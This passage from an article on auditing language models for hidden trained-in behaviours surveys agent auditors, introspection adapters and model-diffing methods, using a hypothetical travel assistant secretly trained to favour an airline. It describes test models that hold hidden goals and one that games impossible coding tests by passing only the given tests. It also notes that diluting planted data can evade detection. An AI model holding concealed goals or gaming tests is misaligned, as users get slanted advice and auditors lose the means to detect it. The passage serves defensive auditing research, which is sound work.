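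Often, though, a tool produced good evidence and the agent still failed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it. One is that agents neglected useful tools. For example, in two-thirds of the runs where agents could ask the model to continue plain text, they never did. Having a helper model write the texts removed much of this problem, which is why the same basic technique worked so much better with one.

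Tools also misled agents. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated those instead. Agents that read summaries of earlier audits questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them. In half of these runs, the agents used their questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which were unrelated to the planted behaviour.

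The third difficulty was getting from a clue to the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. The agents had a good clue in a sparse autoencoder feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but they asked general questions about puzzles and code. An auditor of the travel assistant who saw a feature for "airline punctuality" could easily make the same mistake, because a travel assistant has innocent reasons to represent punctuality. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might use such clues better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

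Training a model to describe its own habits avoids some of this interpretation. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes any of these copies describe its behaviour when asked. An agent with this adapter succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their tests. That lead may have shrunk, since the latest version of AuditBench reports 58.0% for its best tool.

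The adapter reported 16 of the replicated model's 52 biases over 100 questions, while the model without the adapter reported two. The adapter never reported that the model was trying to please reward models. An auditor might therefore learn that an assistant favours Solvane, stresses punctuality and plays down fares, and still have to work out that these habits serve a single goal.

### Comparing a model before and after training

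An auditor who also has the model from before the suspect training, which is usually fine-tuning, can look for what changed. Researchers call this model diffing.

The method in Minder, Dumas and colleagues' *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) starts from random web text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Both models read the same 10,000 texts, and the auditor averages the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

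*δ*ⱼ = average over texts of [ *h*ⱼ(fine-tuned) − *h*ⱼ(original) ]

Auditors can often find the subject of the fine-tuning by translating *δ* into its most closely related words, or by adding it to the model's activations while the model writes. For one model that had learned false facts about baking, *δ* translated into words such as "culinary". An agent that had these results and could ask the two models five questions identified the general subject for 91% of 33 test models. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

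Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the models' output scores. At each position in ordinary text, they compute for every token *v* in the vocabulary

Δ(*v*) = *z*ᵥ(fine-tuned) − *z*ᵥ(original)

where *z*ᵥ is the score of token *v*. They note the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, repeat this over about 30,000 positions, and count which tokens come up most often. On the replicated model with 52 biases, the list pointed to at least a third of them. "Chocolate" and the programming language Kotlin were near the top, and so was "AI", the common theme. Using Spanish or multilingual text brought up names of colours, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish.

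If training had raised the score of "Solvane" wherever an airline's name could come next, this method might well detect it, even if the model contained no representation of a sponsor. But the list doesn't show how the model treats a word. Reward models' bias about Kotlin was to penalise one of the language's features, so the word's high rank reflected the subject of the bias and not a preference for Kotlin. An auditor who found "Solvane" on the list would still have to test whether the model favours the airline, avoids it or only mentions it more.

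Another way to compare models is to see how easily each one learns the suspected behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples but update only a small random share *p* of the trainable weights, usually between 3% and 25%. They then compute

*R* = (strength of the behaviour after training a share *p*) / (strength after training all of them)

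A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need fewer weights to show it openly, which gives a higher *R*. One Qwen model was known to claim, on rare prompts, that it had run code when it hadn't. With 5% of the weights, *R* was 0.64 for that behaviour. It was 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had ever elicited. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from their original model.

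The auditor has to suspect the behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. For the travel assistant, an auditor could train one copy to push Solvane and another to push Norrick, then see which copy learned its preference more easily. If Solvane is the more famous airline, the model might learn to recommend it faster for that reason, so the auditor would want to repeat the comparison on a model with no suspected bias.

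### Why test models may be too easy

Researchers usually make test models by fine-tuning on a single narrow subject, which may make comparisons look more powerful than they are. Minder and colleagues think the traces they found come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can do slightly better by always favouring baking, whatever the text. Cancelling the change along *δ* made three test models worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts, but made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the traces came from overfitting.

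The traces faded when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning. When half the text was unrelated, the agent's average grade never exceeded the one for naming the general subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once, left little or no trace. *Diff Mining* still worked with twice as much unrelated text as relevant text. But a developer might hide a thousand answers about Solvane among a million others, a far greater dilution than either study tested.

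How well an audit works also depends on how the behaviour was trained into the model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and keeps only the strongest direction of the difference. On AuditBench, the method did much better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but little better than the baseline on models trained on transcripts. Training a model on flattering answers about Solvane would resemble training on transcripts, which is the harder case.

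All of these comparisons also require the earlier model or its output scores. The developer has them, and so does anyone who studies an open-weight model with a published original, but a travel company that rents its model usually doesn't.

### From a hidden goal to one recommendation

Proof that a model has a hidden goal doesn't show that the goal determined a particular answer. The model with the chocolate bias presumably also writes brownie recipes, which would contain chocolate even without the bias. Similarly, even if an audit proved that an assistant has a trained-in preference for Solvane, the Lisbon recommendation could still be a coincidence.

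The most direct way to connect the training to the recommendation would be for the developer to train the model again without the flattering answers about Solvane, then give both models the same request and the same saved search results. Marks and colleagues made a similar comparison of their model's general behaviour. When they left out the fake documents and kept the rest of the training, the behaviours that depended on the hidden goal became much rarer.

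Suppose the travel assistant recommends Solvane in 62% of runs and the retrained model does so in 45%. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, between 27% and 89% of the assistant's Solvane recommendations would not have happened without the trained-in preference. The preference would be real, but it might have made no difference to most of the customers who were told to fly Solvane. Two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models, so the developer should retrain several times. It should also retrain with an equal number of unrelated examples removed, for the same reason that an auditor compares deleting a clause with making a harmless edit.

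Retraining a large model is expensive. Using the model from before fine-tuning instead is cheaper, but fine-tuning may also have changed how the assistant weighs a tight budget, so a difference between the two models may have nothing to do with Solvane.

An auditor with no second model can swap the airlines' names in the saved search results and leave the fares and times unchanged. If the assistant recommends the $1,300 flight when it is Solvane's and rejects the same flight when it is Norrick's, the name determined the recommendation. This test gives strong evidence about a single request and needs only ordinary access to the model. It can't distinguish a planted preference from one the model learned from honest reviews, so the auditor would also need evidence from the training data or from a comparison of models.

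Features could link a known goal to a single answer more directly. Marks and colleagues took answers in which their model had shown a bias, strengthened and weakened one feature at a time, and measured how much the probability of the biased text changed. They ranked the features by the size of this effect, and those for reward-model biases came out near the top, even for held-out biases. But the effect was often the opposite of what one would expect, and for some biases strengthening the feature made the biased text much less likely. The ranking also worked well only with large changes to the features. The result suggests that the features were involved in those answers, but it doesn't show how the model used them.

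For the Lisbon recommendation, an auditor would try to find a feature connected to the training examples about Solvane and reset it to its level in the retrained model. If the assistant then recommended Norrick to this customer but still recommended Solvane to customers for whom it was cheaper, that would be good evidence that the trained-in preference had caused the original recommendation. None of the studies here included such a test on a product recommendation.
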